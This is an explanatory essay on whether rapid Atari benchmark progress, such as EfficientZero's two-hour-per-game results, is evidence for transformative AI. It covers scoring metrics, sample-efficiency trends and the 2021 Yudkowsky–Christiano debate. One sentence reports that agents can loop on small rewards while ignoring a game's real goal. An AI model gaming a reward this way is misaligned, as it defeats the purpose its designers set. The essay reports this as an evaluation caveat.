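# Does fast progress on a benchmark predict progress on transformative AI? Atari games and other domains of low economic value in AI forecasting

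## What Atari benchmarks are, and what it would mean for them to predict transformative AI

If AI systems improve very quickly at a task with almost no economic value, such as playing Atari video games, should we expect AI to change the world sooner? This question arose in November 2021 over a system called EfficientZero. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the system, which outscored a human reference player, on average over 26 games, after about two hours of play on each. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, took the result as evidence against researcher Paul Christiano's view that AI progress is mostly gradual. Christiano replied that learning Atari games quickly has hardly any economic relevance, and that the result gave little reason to change a forecast of transformative AI.

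Transformative AI is AI whose wide use would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a definition like this in its forecasting model. It gives scientific research as an example of a task that would probably be enough to transform the world if AI could do it cheaply. Because the definition depends on an AI's effects, a system that played every video game perfectly might not meet it.

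A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Atari games are a low-value domain, meaning one where better performance earns little money directly. They may still have indirect value, because a method invented for Atari might later be used to control a warehouse robot. Much of the dispute is about how often methods transfer in this way.

### Reinforcement learning and the Arcade Learning Environment

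Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system, or agent, takes an action; its environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward; and training adjusts the agent so that its actions bring in more reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. In the standard notation, which Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, also use, the agent tries to maximise the expected value of

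G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Rewards often come late, and this is much of the difficulty. In Pong the agent gains a point only when the ball gets past the opposing paddle, some time after the stroke that won the point. The deep Q-network (DQN), which drew wide attention to Atari games in the 2010s, handles the delay by learning a function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, training moves that estimate toward

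r + γ × (the highest Q among the actions available in the next situation).

In this way, credit spreads backwards from the moment of scoring to the moves that led to it. A neural network computes the estimates from the pixels on the screen, one for each joystick action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one so that it keeps discovering things. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), researchers had combined neural networks with reinforcement learning before DQN, and DQN was important because it showed convincingly that one system could learn useful control from images in many different games.

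*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made such comparisons easy. The software is built on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, and gives every game the same interface. The agent receives the screen, 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The console had more than 500 games. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their first agents on five of them, then tested the agents on 50 others to see how well they played games they had not been tuned for. Researchers later settled on a common set of 57 games, and *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) already reports results on it.

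Atari games appealed to researchers largely because they could be simulated quickly. The console displays 60 frames a second, while the emulator could produce up to 6,000 on 2012 hardware, so an hour of play took as little as 36 seconds, excluding the agent's own computation. The games also keep score, so researchers don't have to pay human judges, and a shared interface lets laboratories compare results. Bellemare and colleagues also valued the games because commercial developers wrote them for human players, so no AI researcher could have shaped the tasks to suit a favourite method. Resemblance to the physical world was not part of the appeal. Bista argues that Atari was complex enough to test perception, control and delayed reward, and needed little enough computation to simulate for millions of steps.

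Bellemare and colleagues hoped from the start that work on games would lead to competence in real settings. They proposed that once Atari became too easy, researchers should move to the Commodore 64, then to Nintendo consoles and on to current machines, with each platform a step toward that goal. Five years later, several of the same people were more guarded. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) warned that a score is not in itself an indicator of AI progress, since in some games an agent can collect small rewards in a loop and ignore what a human would consider the point of the game.

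### Scores, sample efficiency and Atari 100k

Raw points mean little across games. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, notes that Pong scores run from −21 to 21, while scores in Chopper Command can reach 999,900, so a simple average would mostly measure Chopper Command. Researchers therefore rescale each game:

human-normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

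Here "random" is the score from pressing buttons at random and "human" is the score of a reference player. In Breakout, for example, Ye and colleagues list 1.7 points for random play, 30.5 for the human and 16.4 for an agent named SimPLe. SimPLe's normalized score is therefore (16.4 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 51%. A score of 100% matches the reference human, and agents can exceed it. Papers usually summarize results across games with the mean or median of these percentages. The median is popular because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) explains, a very high score on one game can raise the mean however the agent does on the others.

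A score doesn't measure how much practice the agent needed to reach it. Sample efficiency does. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (steps or frames of experience) an algorithm needs to reach a given score on a given task. If one algorithm needs 200 million frames to reach a score and another needs 50 million, the second is four times as sample-efficient at that score.

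This quantity is arguably more economically relevant than the score. Simulated experience costs very little; Dorner cites a system that generated a billion frames of a simulated 3D world for about $25. But a physical robot is slow, expensive and breakable, and it cannot run at a hundred times normal speed. In the years after DQN, Atari systems usually trained on 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second, while people learn to play the same games in minutes.

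*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SimPLe, set a far smaller budget that became the Atari 100k benchmark. An agent gets 100,000 steps to learn each of 26 games. At each step it chooses one action, which the software repeats for four frames. The total is 400,000 frames per game, or about 1 hour and 51 minutes at 60 frames a second. DQN's budget was 500 times larger. Feigenbaum and colleagues were still using the benchmark in November 2026, and they describe its games as needing neither advanced exploration nor memory.

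Atari 100k fixes the amount of practice and compares scores. Dorner instead fixes the score and measures the practice needed to reach it, reasoning that "half the practice" has a clear meaning while "twice the score" does not, since the next hundred points may be much harder to get than the last hundred. The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same advance.

The limit also applies only to experience of the real game, not to computing time. SimPLe learned to predict the next frames of a game and then practised inside its own predictions for about 15.2 million steps, some 150 times its allowance in the real game. The method of Feigenbaum and colleagues improved on an earlier agent but used about eight times as many processor hours. Using extra computation to get more from limited experience is attractive where experience is scarce and computation is cheap, which may be true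 for a robot arm but is not true for every valuable task.

### Three claims about progress

Someone who cites a benchmark in an argument about the future may be claiming that the trend on that benchmark will continue. Dorner found that sample efficiency on Atari had doubled roughly every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score used for comparison. Extending that trend by two years requires a reason to think the rate will hold, but no view about the economy. Applying it to a different domain also requires an estimate of how the rates of progress in the two domains compare. Epoch AI's model made this estimate explicit. It multiplied the past rate of algorithmic progress in computer vision, a field with good historical data, by a "domain transfer multiplier" to get a rate for potentially transformative systems. The settings imply a median multiplier of about two thirds, with an 80% range from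 roughly 0.36 to 1.24. Those values came from an internal poll, so they reflect judgment rather than historical data. Most informal arguments from Atari also depend on a multiplier, usually an unstated one.

Benchmark gains can be misleading evidence for the broader claim that AI research in general is moving fast. Two results from 2019 looked like large advances in learning from little data, but Dorner points out that both essentially used Rainbow, a DQN variant from 2017, with different settings. He suggests that they reflected new interest in learning from little data more than new ideas. Similarly, SimPLe, the method from Kaiser and colleagues, easily beat Rainbow at first, but after other researchers tuned Rainbow for training runs of 100,000 steps, each method was better on 13 of the 26 games. The best known performance at 100,000 steps had risen a lot, but part of that rise could have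 been achieved earlier by tuning an existing algorithm.

An Atari result matters to a forecaster of transformative AI if it brings such AI nearer or is evidence that it is nearer than people had thought. A result could bring it nearer by introducing a learning method that is later used in valuable systems. If the result instead came from cheaper chips, which help game-playing agents and everything else, it would be evidence of broader progress. Either would justify changing a forecast. A smooth trend doesn't imply either, because it could continue for a decade in a domain whose methods are never used elsewhere. A benchmark can also go flat because agents have no more points to win, even as the methods behind the last gains become useful in other domains.

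### Prediction as a likelihood ratio

There is a standard way to make "predicts" exact. Fix a date, so that "transformative AI soon" means, say, within ten years. Then ask how probable the benchmark result would be if transformative AI is coming soon, and how probable it would be if it is not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says how to use it:

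new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a forecaster gives transformative AI soon a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). Scores on a game benchmark then jump. If the forecaster thinks such a jump had a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming soon and a 50% chance if not, the ratio is 1.2, so the odds rise to 0.30 and the forecast rises to about 23%. If the jump had only a 20% chance without transformative AI soon, the ratio would be 3, the odds would rise to 0.75, and the forecast would rise to about 43%.

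| Probability of a jump if transformative AI is soon | Probability of a jump if it is not | Ratio | Forecast after a jump | Forecast after no jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 43% | 11% |

The last column is easy to forget. Anyone who would raise a forecast after a jump has to lower it if the period passes without one, and lower it more if the jump would have been strong evidence.

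A surprising result can also be weak evidence. A result with a probability of 0.03 if transformative AI is soon and 0.025 if it is not would be very surprising in either case, but its likelihood ratio would be only 1.2. So an argument that a jump was enormous, or that nobody predicted it, does not by itself establish anything about transformative AI. It may well bear on whether AI progress tends to be gradual, which was the original subject of the 2021 exchange.

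Forecasters also need to account for how they chose the benchmark. If 20 benchmarks each have an independent 10% chance of a jump in a given year, the chance that at least one jumps is about 88%. A forecaster who waits for the year's most striking result, then reasons as if they had been watching that benchmark from the start, will find what looks like strong evidence nearly every year. Forecasters can also overstate the evidence by counting related results as independent. Ten independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would multiply to about 6.2 and raise a 20% forecast to 61%, but the 26 games of Atari 100k are far from independent, since one improvement to an algorithm can raise scores on many of them.

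Three conditions would have to hold for the ratio to be large. First, the gain would have to come from a technical advance, rather than from retuning or a burst of attention to a neglected measure. Second, the gain would have to extend beyond games. This could happen through reused methods, as Ye and colleagues hoped when they suggested that learning from less data would make reinforcement learning practical in robotics, healthcare and advertising, where experience is hard to obtain. It could also happen if systems that do well at games tend to do well at other tasks, whether or not any particular technique carries over. Third, ability on tests would have to turn into work that people pay for, on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Either route is enough to meet the second condition, but if the first or third condition fails, the ratio stays close to 1.

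## What an Atari score measures and how fast scores have risen

### From DQN to MuZero

DeepMind first described DQN in 2013, with results on seven Atari games. A larger study of 49 games followed in 2015, and Fan credits DQN as the first algorithm to reach human-level control on a large number of games. Researchers then improved it one component at a time. For example, DQN predicts future reward using the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Double DQN reduces this bias by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value. Distributional methods predict the spread of rewards that might follow an action, while DQN predicts only the average. In 2017 Rainbow combined these and several other changes in one agent and got much better results than DQN.

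MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, learns a model of the game without being given the rules. Like a chess program, it tries out sequences of moves before choosing one. Dorner reports that its median human-normalized score was 731% after 200 million frames per game.

Part of the rise in scores came from much longer training. Between 2015 and 2020, the most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game to 90 billion, or 47.6 years of play. This 450-fold increase amounts to a doubling about every seven months. It was feasible because laboratories ran many copies of the emulator in parallel and moved to faster chips. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, while MuZero's largest runs processed 20 billion in 12 hours.

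To estimate the effect of extra play, Dorner compared the best median score at any number of frames with the best at 200 million frames. The best median doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months at 200 million. Dorner therefore attributes roughly half of the progress to additional play, and the rest to better algorithms and more computation per frame. The split is rough because there were few data points. Still, using the unrestricted scores to measure progress in algorithms would have overestimated its pace by about a factor of two, and by more if extra computation per frame caused much of the remaining progress.

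Large training runs no longer require a large laboratory. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) added six later improvements to Rainbow and trained the agent on a desktop PC. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, was 760% over 60 games.

### Montezuma's Revenge and Agent57

An agent can have a median score of several hundred percent and still fail completely on some games. The best-known failure was on Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers call its rewards sparse because the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and climb up to a key in the first room before the score changes.

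DQN scored nothing on this game because its learning rule can spread credit backwards only from a reward that the agent has received. If every reward so far has been zero, estimates of zero everywhere satisfy the rule perfectly, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. It can reach the key only by chance. If reaching the key took ten particular choices in a row from the 18 joystick actions, random play would get them right about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. In the real game, many sequences reach the key, but they are far longer than ten steps. More practice helps little because the agent mostly repeats the same few seconds near the starting point.

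Go-Explore, which researchers at Uber introduced in 2019, solved this problem by storing the places it had reached. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place. For each place, it saves the emulator's state and the best route found so far. It then picks a stored place, restores the saved state, plays randomly from there for a while and stores any new places it finds. The agent can therefore explore the fifth room without having to survive the first again each time. Once this search has found high-scoring routes, a neural network learns to imitate them in a version of the game with some randomness. Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best.

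Go-Explore relies on an emulator's ability to restore a game to an earlier state. Nobody can restore a warehouse robot and the warehouse to exactly how they were ten minutes ago. The designers also had to decide what counts as a different place, and a coarse image that works for one game may hide important differences in another. Fan notes that Go-Explore did poorly on games such as Breakout, Boxing and Demon Attack. The advance on Montezuma's Revenge was real, but Go-Explore solved a narrower problem than the score suggests.

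Agent57, a DeepMind system from 2020, was the first to exceed the human baseline on all 57 games, though it learns each game separately. It gets an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it can learn before the score changes. Too large a bonus would draw it away from scoring in games where points are easy to find, so Agent57 learns a family of strategies that differ in how much weight they give to novelty and to later rewards. As it plays a game, it shifts toward the strategies that are earning the most points.

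Agent57's designers used a capped score, which counts anything above 100% as 100%, so an agent gets a perfect average only if it at least matches the reference human on every game. Fan reports that Agent57 was the best agent available by that measure. It was behind MuZero on the ordinary mean and median, because MuZero scored far above the human baseline on many games, though below it on a few. Go-Explore was ahead of Agent57 on the mean alone. Agent57 also needed about 100 billion frames per game, or 52.7 years of play, which Fan points out is longer than Atari games had existed.

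### Two hours of play: the record from 2019 to 2026

On Atari 100k, where agents get only about two hours of play per game, scores rose very quickly and then slowed. The table gives the reported averages for some of the leading agents.

| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 44% | 14% | – |
| SPR | 2020 | 70% | 42% | – |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 195% | 109% | 102% |
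| BBF | 2023 | 225% | 92% | – |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 243% | 129% | – |
| Simulus | 2025 | 165% | 98% | 99% |
| EASimulus | January 2026 | 182% | 77% | 100% |
| ITC | May 2026 | 162% | 98% | 109% |

The means and medians up to 2024 come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which extended EfficientZero's combination of a learned model and look-ahead search to tasks such as controlling simulated robots. The averages the paper states for its own agent differ slightly from those calculated from its printed game scores, which are a mean of about 268% and a median of about 123%. With either set of averages, EfficientZero V2 appears to have the highest published mean and median. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named it as the record holder in July 2025, and the 2026 agents in the table have lower means and medians.

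Those agents don't search ahead when they play, which saves computation. *From Observations to Events* (2026), which introduced EASimulus, left search-based agents out of its comparison for this reason, and described its interquartile mean of 100% as a first for agents that learn a model of the game. But EfficientZero, which also learns a model, had reached 102% by 2021, according to *MINT* (2026). *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026), the source for ITC, likewise claims the best interquartile mean, 109%, in a comparison that leaves out EfficientZero V2. The per-game averages for EfficientZero V2 imply an interquartile mean of roughly 130%. A forecaster who counted every claimed state of the art would have recorded two advances in 2026, although the overall record had not changed since 2024.

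Progress looks even slower on the games where agents are weak. The optimality gap measures this as the average shortfall from 100%, counting scores above 100% as zero shortfall. *MINT* reports a gap of 37 percentage points for EfficientZero. ITC's gap, almost five years later, was 38, and the game scores for EfficientZero V2 imply about 34. On the treasure-hunting game Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8 points against 69,571 for the reference human. It scored zero on Freeway, in which a chicken must cross a road to score a point, although SimPLe had scored 20.3 in 2019.

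This evidence does not show that agents have hit a limit. Fewer people may have been trying to raise the search-based record after 2024. The 26 games in Atari 100k are also the easier part of the Atari collection. They don't include Montezuma's Revenge, so a high average on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well an agent explores.

### How one game, or a rerun, can change an average

ITC is a modified version of Simulus, and the comparison between them shows how much one game can matter. In Breakout, Simulus scored 148.9 points and ITC scored 75.4. With random play at 1.7 and the human at 30.5, those scores become

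Simulus: (148.9 − 1.7) / 28.8 = 511%

ITC: (75.4 − 1.7) / 28.8 = 256%

The difference of 255 percentage points on Breakout, divided by 26 games, lowers ITC's mean by almost 10 points. Simulus has the higher mean over all 26 games, 165% to 162%, but without Breakout ITC would lead by about 158% to 151%. The interquartile mean, which discards the extreme scores, rose from 99% to 109%.

Breakout has this much influence because agents play it far better than the reference human did, and there is no cap on how much one game can add to the mean. In the results for EfficientZero V2, five games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) account for about two thirds of the mean. The distortion grows with larger budgets. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports an agent with a mean of 3,133% and a median of 409% over 56 games.

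The median has a different weakness, since it depends on one or two games in the middle. For 26 games it is the midpoint between the 13th and 14th best scores. In the published results for Simulus, those were Freeway at 108% and Up N Down at 89%, which gives a median of 98%. When *From Observations to Events* reran Simulus with five runs per game and the recommended settings, the median was 74%. Most scores were similar, but Up N Down fell to 28% and Kung Fu Master fell from 140% to 90%, so the two middle scores became 90% and 58%. Two evaluations of the same algorithm therefore differed by an amount that would look like a substantial advance if a new algorithm had produced it.

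Random variation is large because an agent's early luck affects what it learns next. If it finds a good tactic in the first few minutes, the rest of its limited experience will be more useful. Researchers can reduce this variation by averaging over more runs, or seeds, but each run takes computation, and *MINT* lists only three runs per game for EfficientZero's averages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* proposed the interquartile mean and the optimality gap as more robust summaries, along with confidence intervals to show how much a result might change if the experiment were repeated.

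Even with those methods, small gains are hard to judge. Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF into one larger agent and raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%. The combined agent was better on 15 of the 26 games. If the two agents were equally good and each game were a coin toss, the combined agent would win at least 15 games about 28% of the time. The size of the wins is further evidence of improvement, so the gain may well be real. But both agents used a setting that needs less compute than the one that gives BBF its best results, so 96% was not a new record.

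### Evaluation rules and human baselines

Two laboratories can report different scores for the same agent because they follow different rules. Some end a practice game when the player loses a life, which teaches the agent that losing a life is bad, while others play until the game is over. Some report the best score an agent reached at any point in training, and others its average near the end. Machado and colleagues catalogued these differences and recommended common rules. The Atari emulator also has no randomness, so the same joystick actions always produce the same game, and an agent can memorise a long sequence without learning to react to the screen. To counter this, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions, where a quarter of the time the emulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

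Two reasonable scoring rules can rank the same agents differently. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) compared agents on ten games by their scores over the last tenth of training. When it used scores over all of training, Rainbow and IQN, another descendant of DQN, swapped places. The first rule rewards the skill an agent ends up with, while the second also rewards learning quickly.

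Comparisons of scores also depend on the choice of baseline. *Code to Control* (2026) used synthesized programs to play six Atari games. The programs outscored PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on all six when PPO had 100,000 steps of practice. PPO normally discards the data it collects soon after learning from it, so it is a weak baseline when practice is limited. With much more practice, PPO caught up on some of the games, but the programs stayed ahead on half.

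"Superhuman" is also a weaker description than it sounds. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the usual reference human as someone with two hours of play. The 100% mark set by that person is easy to pass in some games and very hard in others. In Boxing the reference score was 12.1 points, so ITC's 91.9 points count as 765%. In Seaquest it was 42,055, and EfficientZero V2 reached less than 5% of the human level.

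Some researchers compare agents with human world records instead. On the usual scale, the world records average 123,000%, while LBC, the strongest agent in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, averages 11,236%. Fan gives Agent57 a mean of 126% of the world records, but a few games with enormous scores can produce that figure, so it doesn't show that Agent57 has overtaken the best human players. When each game is capped at 200%, LBC averages 77% and no agent reaches 80%.

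### Dorner's doubling times

Dorner's study avoids some of these problems by measuring how much practice an agent needs to reach a fixed score. Rerunning years of algorithms would have been very expensive, so Dorner used the training curves in published papers, which plot an agent's score against the frames it has seen. Dorner chose a target, such as DQN's median score over the 57 games, and read off where each later algorithm's curve first crossed it. Dorner then plotted the fewest frames any algorithm had needed by each publication date and fitted an exponential trend. The data included papers that didn't beat the record, so that long periods without progress would lower the estimated rate of improvement.

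Sample efficiency in reaching DQN's score doubled every 11 months. For the scores of three stronger agents, the doubling times were 10, 15 and 18 months. Dorner also applied the method to simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker. Doubling times ranged from 5 to 24 months, depending on the task and target, when the agent received the body's exact position and speed, and from 4 to 9 months when it had to work from images.

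Progress was less steady than a doubling time suggests. Atari results improved little in 2016, then improved quickly after the first distributional methods appeared in 2017. The best result Dorner could include for the full set of games was from 2018. Reading numbers off a graph also adds error, and a lucky spike in one curve can remain the record for years. DQN's published curve fell further short of its reported score than most others did, which may have made the starting point look worse and later progress look faster.

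Most of the early researchers tuned their agents for the highest final score rather than for using few frames, because they could simulate as many as they liked. Dorner later remarked that sample efficiency seemed to have attracted much interest only from late 2019. Tuning Rainbow to learn from few frames improved its sample efficiency more than tenfold, mainly by making it learn more often from experience it had already collected. At one doubling every 11 months, a tenfold gain is about three years of progress. Some of the measured trend could therefore reflect a change in researchers' goals. Dorner doubts that this explains most of the trend, because the early results were not systematically above the fitted line, as they would have been if those agents had wasted frames.

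The trend also can't continue indefinitely. Dorner calculated that if it continued for the simulated walker, within six and a half years an agent would be able to learn to walk from a single sample, which is almost certainly impossible.

### What "fast" means in different units

Dorner concluded that sample efficiency had improved at rates comparable to algorithmic progress elsewhere in deep learning. The comparison for image recognition was a 2020 estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The last column of the table converts each estimate into a yearly gain.

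| Field | What researchers counted | Time to halve it | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | Frames of play | 10–18 months | 1.6–2.3 times |
| Simulated bodies, exact state | Steps of practice | 5–24 months | 1.4–5.3 times |
| Simulated bodies, images | Steps of practice | 4–9 months | 2.5–8 times |
| Image recognition | Computation | 16 months | 1.7 times |
| Language models | Computation | About 8 months | 2.8 times |

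On these figures, progress on Atari was not unusually fast. The range of Atari estimates includes the rate for image recognition, and the central estimate for language models, which have far more economic value, is faster than any of the Atari estimates. Only control from images stands out as fast, and its data covered a short period when many researchers were explicitly aiming at sample efficiency. So the table gives little support to the idea that progress is generally faster in low-value domains than in valuable ones.

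It can't settle the question, though, because frames and computation are different resources, and researchers often use more of one to save on the other. One of the retuned versions of Rainbow used 32 times as much computation per frame. If it needed a tenth as many frames, it used about three times as much computation in total. That would be a tenfold improvement by Dorner's measure, which counts frames, but a decline in efficiency by the measure Hernandez and Brown used for images, which counts computation.

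The measured rate of progress also depends on whether one counts money or computation. In DAWNBench, a public competition, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 88 to 184 between October 2017 and September 2018, depending on which early entry is the baseline. The cost halved about every seven weeks, while in the same field the computation needed to match AlexNet was halving every 16 months.

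## The 2021 dispute over EfficientZero

EfficientZero could look like a 500-fold or a fourfold improvement, depending on which earlier agent a reader compared it with. Yudkowsky and Christiano had to sort this out before they could discuss their deeper disagreement about where transformative AI is likely to come from.

### How EfficientZero works

MuZero, the DeepMind agent that EfficientZero modifies, converts the latest screens of a game into an internal state, a large array of numbers. A learned model uses an internal state and a possible action to predict the next internal state and the reward. Another network estimates the state's value, meaning the total reward still to come, and identifies promising actions.

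The agent chooses each move by building a tree of possible futures. It tries an action in its model, then tries another from the predicted state. EfficientZero extends this tree 50 times per move. The search favors actions that have a high estimated value, that the network assigns a high probability, or that the search has rarely tried. Training then raises the network's probabilities for the actions the search visited most, which gives the next search a better starting point.

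Ye and colleagues started from a version of MuZero that also reruns the search on recordings of earlier play, so it can learn repeatedly from the same experience. Their implementation still reached a mean of only 56% on Atari 100k. They traced the poor result to three weaknesses and made one change to address each.

MuZero's model learns only from rewards, values and choices of action. When the score rarely changes, these carry little information about what will happen next in the game. But one step later the agent sees the real next screen and converts it into an internal state. EfficientZero trains the model to predict that state:

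model(current state, action) ≈ state computed from the next screen

A reward is one number, while a state contains at least a few hundred numbers, so each step of play now gives the network much more to learn from. EfficientZero makes the same comparison for predictions up to five steps ahead. The network could make these comparisons match by giving every screen the same internal state, but it then couldn't predict rewards, which training still requires.

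The next change concerns the timing of rewards. If the ball in Pong is heading past a paddle that isn't moving, it is easy to foresee that the player will lose a point and hard to say on exactly which frame. MuZero tries to predict the reward at each step, and its errors accumulate as the search looks further ahead. EfficientZero predicts the total over several steps, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix:

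value prefix = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

The search adds this total to the estimated value of the state reached after k steps, so it doesn't need the timing of each reward. Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on a fixed set of Pong recordings. The network that predicted individual rewards fitted the training recordings better but made larger errors on held-out recordings, which suggests that it had partly memorised the timing.

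The last change deals with stale data. To learn the value of a state, MuZero adds the rewards from five recorded steps to the estimated value of the state where those steps ended. If the recording dates from early in training, the rewards show what a much worse player would have earned. EfficientZero relies on fewer recorded steps when the recording is older, then runs a new search from the point where it stops:

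target = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ + γˡ × (value from the new search)

Here the u's are recorded rewards, and l is at most five. The correction reduced the average error in the target from 0.657 to 0.569 for early recordings of Up N Down. This improvement is modest, and the correction would be unnecessary if fresh experience were plentiful.

Ye and colleagues then removed each change in turn and retrained the agent on all 26 games.

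| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without next-state prediction | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without the stale-data correction | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| SPR (2020) | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

Next-state prediction matters most. Removing it lowers EfficientZero's median score below that of SPR, the best earlier agent on this benchmark, while removing either of the other changes leaves the median above SPR's. The idea was not new. SPR already learned to predict its own future internal states, but it had no search. Much of EfficientZero's gain therefore came from combining SPR's main idea with MuZero's search.

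EfficientZero beat the reference human on 14 of the 26 games. Its median score is the midpoint between its scores on Pong (116%) and Q*bert (102%). Breakout, at 1,432%, accounts for more than 40% of its gain over SPR in mean score. Without Breakout, EfficientZero's mean would still be about twice SPR's, at about 145% compared with about 71%.

### Why the comparison with DQN flatters EfficientZero

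The most quoted comparison was with DQN, which had a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games after 200 million frames. EfficientZero had a somewhat lower mean and a somewhat higher median after 400,000 frames, so Ye and colleagues could say that it came close to DQN with 1/500 of the data.

The arithmetic is right, but only part of the factor of 500 is due to EfficientZero. DQN was not designed to learn from few frames, and retuning its descendant Rainbow had already improved sample efficiency more than tenfold. The factor also counts all 200 million frames of DQN's training. Atari scores often level off, so DQN may have come close to its final level much earlier.

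EfficientZero also does far more computation for each frame. It searches before every move and again when it revisits old play, so part of the saving in data came from extra computation. Isolating the new method's contribution would require measuring how much play the best earlier low-data agent would need to match EfficientZero, which nobody had done when the argument began.

### Yudkowsky's claim and Gwern's estimate

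The argument over EfficientZero was part of a longer debate about how AI will improve. Christiano expected AI to get better gradually at economically important tasks, including AI research, so that the first transformative systems would follow slightly weaker ones that were already very valuable. This gradual improvement could still take only a few years. Yudkowsky thought general intelligence might begin to work once enough pieces were in place, much as he believed it had in human evolution, and that there might be little economic sign of it beforehand.

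On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that EfficientZero, if the result was true, looked like "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. He considered MuZero's line of research the closest to general intelligence and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it. He reasoned that if a university team could suddenly do far better, progress was not gradual even at the frontier. He added that he did not know how much play MuZero would have needed to reach the same scores.

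In the discussion, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah first looked at the scores. An early version of the results described EfficientZero's mean and median scores as 170% and 180% better than SPR's, or 2.7 and 2.8 times as high. Yudkowsky replied that such ratios were almost meaningless, and that the useful measure was how many times more experience the earlier method would need to reach the same scores. Christiano agreed.

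Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI who publishes as Gwern, supplied an estimate. Reading from a graph, Gwern put EfficientZero at about 190% of the human score after 200,000 frames, and MuZero at about 50%. If MuZero's score kept rising in proportion to its experience, then:

extra experience needed = 190 / 50 = 3.8 times

frames needed = 3.8 × 200,000 = 760,000

People in the discussion used "frames" loosely. Yudkowsky gave EfficientZero's budget as 100,000 frames, but it was 100,000 steps of four frames each. Dividing MuZero's 200 million frames by 100,000 gives a maximum improvement of 2,000 times, a figure that came up in the discussion, but the correct maximum is 500. Gwern's ratio avoids this problem as long as both scores come from the same point in training. The figure of 760,000 is affected, because if Gwern's scores belong to the full budget of 400,000 frames, MuZero would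 need about 1.5 million.

The assumption of a nearly straight learning curve matters much more. Agents usually learn more slowly as they improve. If the score is proportional to the number of frames raised to some power a, MuZero would need 3.8^(1/a) times as many frames to catch up. This multiple is Gwern's 3.8 when a = 1, about 5.9 when a = 0.75, and about 14 when a = 0.5, where quadrupling the frames only doubles the score. If the curve levelled off below 190%, MuZero could never catch up.

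Christiano suspected that the true gain was more than fourfold. Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not studied the question systematically because longer runs were too expensive. The fourfold figure that both sides later used was therefore a rough extrapolation, and a fairly ordinary amount of curvature would have raised it above tenfold.

### Christiano's reply

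Christiano thought even a fourfold gain in sample efficiency in one year could fit a fast but fairly steady trend. He guessed that MuZero was about twice as sample-efficient as the best method a year earlier, which was perhaps four times as efficient as the one from the year before that. With EfficientZero, the gains in successive years would then be four, two and four times. They multiply to 32 over three years, a doubling about every seven months, which is faster than any rate Dorner measured for Atari. Dorner thought at the time that EfficientZero was better than expected for that year but not extremely far off the trend.

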